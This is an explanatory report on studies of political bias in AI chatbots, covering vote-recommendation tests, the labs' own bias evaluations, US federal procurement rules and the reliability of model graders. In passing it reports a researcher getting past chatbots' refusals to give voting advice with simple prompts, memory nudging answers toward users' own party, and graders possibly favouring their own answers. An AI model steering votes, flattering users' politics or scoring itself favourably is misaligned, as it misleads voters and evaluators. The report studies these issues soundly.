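The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports on a study by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots. When ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave biased answers, they leaned left, while Grok's biased answers leaned mainly right.

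The Washington Post published a more widely discussed test in June. The newspaper asked models political questions and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent. Grok skewed left more often than not, as did Arya, which had landed at the far right of Pew's scale a few months earlier. Gab may have changed Arya in between, or the two tests may measure different things.

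The Post's unusual instructions limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, which leaves little room for a second point of view. A critic reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got figures similar to the Post's, and then removed the restrictions one at a time. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Set-up | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 (%) |
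|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| Without the word limit | 62.0 | 16.7 |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| The same, on contested questions only | 15.8 | 0.0 |

The last row depends on a judgment about which questions are fair. The Post asked, for example, whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans would say no, so a model that also says no hasn't shown a left-wing bias. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. Judging by the percentages, this probably cut the list from 30 questions to 19. If so, the 11 discarded questions had produced about 70 percent of the one-sided answers that GPT-5.5 still gave without the instructions.

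The critique is convincing about one-sidedness, but it does not refute the lean, because a model can mention both sides every time and still favour the left. The critic therefore had two newer models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, regrade the answers to the contested questions for their overall leaning. GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of centre 67 percent of the time, though only 10.5 percent were solidly left. Claude Opus 4.8's answers were even-handed 81 percent of the time and centre-left 16 percent of the time. The grading models were made by the companies under test, but the critic checked samples by hand, and the result is unfavourable to OpenAI.

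The prompt's wording had a large effect, as it did in Röttger and colleagues' tests. A word limit and a few lines on style moved GPT-5.5's result by 46 percentage points.

The critic also points out that the parties move. Republicans used to be sceptical of tariffs, for example, and many now support them. A model that has given the same answer on tariffs since 2023 would look further left today if the grader compared it with current Republican positions. The Political Compass Test is less affected by this because it scores the same statements by a fixed formula, but tests built around the two US parties could show a leftward drift in a model that hasn't changed.

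### Choosing a candidate

The most lopsided result of 2026 came from a test by the research studio Convovo. On 21 October, two weeks before the US midterm elections, it asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor, three times per race. GPT picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time, and Grok picked the Republican 92 percent of the time. The prompt told the models to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding", according to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report on the test.

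Those percentages leave out refusals, which were common. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports, using Convovo's public data, that GPT declined 313 times out of 1,437 and Grok 375 times. With refusals included, GPT picked a Democrat 75 percent of the time and Grok picked a Republican 66 percent of the time.

The local electorate affected the models' choices less than one might expect. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. But a choice between two candidates reveals little about the strength of a preference, because a model with a slight but consistent preference for one party would pick that party almost every time.

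The two models also seem to have reached their picks differently. Both could search the web. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates in a sample of 30 races, GPT still picked the Democrat in 24. Grok refused in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, concludes that GPT's preference is in the model and that Grok's comes from what it searches for and finds. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers. Parikh's explanation is plausible, but the follow-up also listed the candidates, which the original prompt did not, so it changed more than search. Grok's API also added about 1,240 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of hidden input to every request, and nobody outside the company knows what they contained.

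OpenAI objected that the test used a developer API with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT declines to tell users how to vote. Convovo's own test supports the second point, because both consumer apps refused the same question. Parikh later got around the refusals with simple prompts, and the apps' picks largely matched the API's. He argues that the lean could also show up in less direct conversations, such as those about which issues matter most in a race.

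An audit of real accounts supports part of OpenAI's objection. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, from 31 October to 3 November. A browser extension sent political questions through each user's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two grader models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the answers from -3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without information about which ones had used memory. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright endorsement.

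So ordinary ChatGPT users almost never saw the kind of answer that Convovo's prompt produced. The audit doesn't show whether the other answers they saw leaned left, because the researchers designed it to isolate the effect of memory. They found that memory moved answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The results are preliminary and the average effect is tiny, but single answers could change a lot. One Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer scored 0 with memory off, but with memory on got one scored -3 that recommended the Democratic candidate.

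The two movements would mostly cancel out in an average over equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so the average lean would not show them, just as it did not show most of the change between the two Grok releases.

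## The labs' claims of lower bias, and the political pressure on them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all published claims in 2025 about how little political bias their newest models had. At the time, the US government, a large potential customer, was making political neutrality a condition of purchase.

### The order and the contracts

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models must be accurate and objective and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily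 see them. A supplier that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

The order is milder than its title. It covers only government purchases, and suppliers can be open about ideological judgments by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or an evaluation. It sets no test or passing score and does not require models to move to the right.

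*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued by the White House budget office (OMB) on 11 December, explains how agencies should apply the order. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They must request basic documents from every supplier, such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and test results. They may also request the results of the supplier's own bias tests, such as one that uses pairs of prompts on political topics. Hickok (2026) points out that this lets suppliers evaluate themselves.

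The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, then wrote a contract clause. The March 2026 draft named DEI as an "ideological dogma" (Fox Rothschild, *What GSA’s new draft AI procurement clause could mean*, 2026). After industry objected, the agency mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to make sure their models are accurate and objective, but the government may run its own tests for bias and can suspend a model at any time. Suppliers must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias.

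That clause took effect on 19 October. The next day the Pentagon issued its own contract templates and called compliance with the White House's directives mandatory, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026).

### OpenAI's 30 percent

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published eleven weeks after Trump signed the order, reported that GPT-5 had reduced bias by 30 percent. The figure comes from a test of about 500 prompts, which cover 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. For the US border, the neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded".

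GPT-5 thinking, the reasoning version of the new model, graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing a political question without a good reason

Each answer then got an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3, an older reasoning model, scored 0.138. A 30 percent reduction from GPT-4o's score is a drop of about 0.03, which would put GPT-5 at about 0.075. If the baseline is o3, the drop is about 0.04.

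That arithmetic slightly understates OpenAI's improvement, because even the reference answers the company wrote to illustrate objectivity don't score zero, so models can't be expected to either. If the reference answers scored 0.03, for example, the avoidable bias would have fallen by about 42 percent.

A bigger limitation is that the score doesn't show whether a model leans left or right. A model that amplifies liberal anger can get the same score as one that amplifies conservative anger, so a model could move from one side to the other without its score changing. OpenAI reports one directional finding, that charged liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

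GPT-5's lower score on OpenAI's test is therefore compatible with the tests that place GPT-5 models to the left of GPT-4o. Those tests require the model to take a position, whereas OpenAI's test gives a better score to a model that doesn't volunteer one. A model that offered opinions less often, but gave more left-wing ones when pushed, would score better on OpenAI's test and further left on the Political Compass Test.

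OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes nonpolitical responses, such as recipes and code, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were about politics, up to 1 percent of political responses could show signs of bias.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because OpenAI's post gives only sample prompts and a simplified version of the grader's instructions.

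### Anthropic's paired prompts

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 13 November 2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair make the same kind of request, such as for a persuasive essay or a funny story, from opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores badly. Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions.

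The grader also recorded how often models acknowledged the opposing view and how often they refused. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view most often, in 46 percent of answers, and Grok 4 almost never refused.

Anthropic ran the Claude models with their usual system prompt, which tells them to be balanced on politics, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The company says system prompts can make an appreciable difference. This may have favoured Claude over GPT-5, although Gemini came first without a system prompt.

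The test ran once, on models that were all current at the time, so it ranks companies but can't show whether any company's models had changed. Anthropic had reported on political bias for each new model since February 2025, but it used an earlier, manual version of the test.

Two later publications give results for a second date. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports new scores, and *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests other companies' newer models on the public prompts. The table shows even-handedness in percent.

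| Company | November 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96 | Grok 4.3: 53 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95 | Claude Opus 4.7: 95 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89 | GPT-5.5: 90 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 66 | – |

Claude and GPT hardly moved, and Claude had little room to improve. Grok's 43-point drop is probably real. The grader and settings differed between the two dates, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large drop. Timoneda also found that Grok 4.3 had stopped agreeing with liberal users while still agreeing with conservatives.

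### Meta and Llama 4

Meta was the only one of the three companies to say which way the bias ran. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics, as Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) reports. It blamed this on the training data available on the internet. Its stated goal was a model that could explain both sides of a contentious issue.

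Meta said Llama 4 refused less than 2 percent of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7 percent before, according to EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions*. However, answering more questions doesn't make the answers less left-wing.

Outside tests give little support to Meta's claim of lower bias. In Anthropic's test of six models, Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate (9 percent) and the lowest even-handedness score. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's essay test placed it further left than Llama 2 and Llama 3.

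### A test across many releases

Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, also built their own test. They ran it on models going back to GPT-4, which makes it the best available check on whether models became less biased over time.

They paired 50 left-coded topics with right-coded counterparts, such as socialism with capitalism and Obama with Reagan. They then asked models to describe how good or how bad each one is, in five wordings. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make "a blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique.

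A grader model, GPT-5.5, produced two scores. Sentiment Consistency measures whether the two answers in a pair use similar framing, based on a list of 38 manipulation techniques, such as adding caveats for one side only. Helpfulness Consistency, despite its name, is the average helpfulness of all answers, so a model that half-helps both sides gets the same 50 percent as one that fully helps one side and refuses the other. Neither score shows which side a model favours.

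These are the results for OpenAI's models, in percent:

| Model | Average | Helpfulness Consistency | Sentiment Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.8 | 53.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o | 40.4 | 52.4 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.2 | 66.8 | 27.6 |
| o3 | 61.0 | 87.2 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5 | 64.7 | 86.8 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.1 | 72.3 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.0 | 50.8 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 76.3 | 38.0 |

On this test, GPT-5 showed less bias than both GPT-4o and o3, as OpenAI claimed. But GPT-5.2 lost most of that gain, and GPT-5.5 recovered only part of it.

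The swings in the average come mostly from helpfulness, which reflects how willing each model was to make a one-sided case on request. Helpfulness rose by 34 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, then fell by 36 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Sentiment rose by 14 points and then fell by 7. The framing score changed less. It was about 28 percent for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and has been somewhat higher in every release since GPT-5.

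o3 is the worst model in OpenAI's test but the second best in Phan and colleagues' test, probably because the two tests reward different behaviour. Phan and colleagues want a model to argue for whatever the user names, and equally well for both sides, whereas OpenAI penalises a model for picking up the user's slant.

Claude models show a similar tension between consistent framing and helpfulness. Claude 3 Opus has the highest framing score of the past releases compared, 48.6 percent, because cautious answers tend to resemble each other, but its helpfulness score is only 24.4 percent. Its successors were more helpful, and the average of the two scores rose from 36.5 percent for Claude 3 Opus to 51.8 percent for Opus 4.7. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, framing became more consistent, but helpfulness fell by about as much.

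They also asked some of the newest models to choose between policy proposals and placed them on a scale with US politicians, whose preferences another language model had simulated. Joe Biden is at -9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. GPT-5.5 is at -8.0, Claude Opus 4.7 at -5.0 and Grok 4.3 at +3.0. Claude's refusals counted as ties, which may have moved its score towards the centre. GPT-5.5 treats the two sides more consistently than GPT-4o did on the paired prompts, but its policy choices are still close to those of Democratic politicians.

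The test treats any difference in framing within a pair as bias. This is debatable, because two politicians or policies may have different records, and an accurate model would then describe them differently. The order's two principles, truth and neutrality, can conflict in the same way.

### Models grading models

All three tests use a language model as the grader. A grader may share the blind spots of the models it grades, or give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5 thinking graded its own answers.

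Anthropic responded by regrading a sample with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human raters in a similar exercise. Chance could account for much of this agreement. About 90 percent of all pairs passed, and two graders that each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree 82 percent of the time.

The graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite but didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude failed such pairs. Llama 4 therefore scored very low partly because Claude graded more strictly.

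Phan and colleagues repeated their test of current models with four graders from different companies and report that the ranking held. That was true of their own specially trained model, which came first every time, but the commercial models changed places. Of the six they compared, GPT-5.5 had the best average when it was the grader and came fourth under each of the other three. The gaps between those models are tiny, so this is weak evidence of self-preference, but it does show that a lead of a point or two is not meaningful.

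The 20-point swings between OpenAI's releases are much more reliable. The same grader scored all of them, and any bias towards closely related models would have helped GPT-5.2 more than the older GPT-5.

Even when graders agree with each other, people may not agree with them. Grok 4 scored 96 percent for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, but Americans in Westwood and Grimmer's study judged Grok the most left-wing of the models tested.

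### Repair, concession or by-product

The labs present their work as fixing a real fault. Anthropic has the best evidence that its work began before the political pressure. It says that since early 2024, before Trump's re-election, it has trained Claude on traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. The only source for that date is Anthropic's own post from November 2025, and the company also says it regularly revises the traits. OpenAI describes its test as the result of a "months-long effort", which could have started before or after the order. GPT-5 came out in early August 2025, about two weeks after Trump signed the order, so the order can't have shaped much of its training, but the administration's views on "woke AI" were already known.

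Several news outlets read the same announcements as concessions to the administration. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* calls Anthropic's test "likely tied" to the White House's rule, though it acknowledges that Anthropic doesn't give this reason. It makes the same argument about OpenAI. It also points to one of Claude's intended traits, respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". If that trait dates from early 2024, it is poor evidence of a concession to a government that took office in 2025.

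The case for a concession to political pressure is stronger for Meta. Experts told Axios that its push to reduce bias seemed more about catering to the right than about neutrality, and Gizmodo's *Meta says its latest AI model is less woke* links it to Mark Zuckerberg's efforts to win favour with the administration. Llama 4 came out three months before the order, so the order can't be the cause, but it also came out three months after the inauguration. Meta openly said it wanted to correct a left-wing lean, but its motive is still a guess.

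Political pressure explains why the labs published these tests better than it explains how the models behave. Under the order, suppliers can disclose evaluations, among other documents, to show compliance, so OpenAI and Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish theirs. Anthropic's paired-prompt test may also have influenced OMB, which named prompt pairs as an example a month after the company published it.

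In early 2026, federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company resisted the Pentagon's demand to use its model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The dispute was about military use rather than bias.

The remaining possibility is that political changes are a by-product of technical ones. Liu and colleagues suggested this for the 2023 snapshots, which predate all of this pressure. It also fits OpenAI's uneven record since then. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, the month of OMB's guidance, and its consistency score was almost back to GPT-4o's level. If OpenAI were steadily giving in to federal pressure, it would be very unlikely to have planned that result. A general change in how readily the models comply with requests would explain it better, and Dai and colleagues found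 that refusal rates change between releases.

Phan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 1,000 prompts to treat both sides consistently, and its average on their test rose from 36 to 78 percent. Its policy preferences, which they hadn't targeted, also moved right, from -8.1 to -5.0 on the scale of politicians. A lab that wanted only even-handedness could therefore end up with a model that scores further right.

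Grok is the exception, because Musk announced the changes he wanted. Brookings found no meaningful shift in the other mainstream chatbots in late 2025, so if their makers were trying to please the administration by moving the models to the right, they had made little progress.
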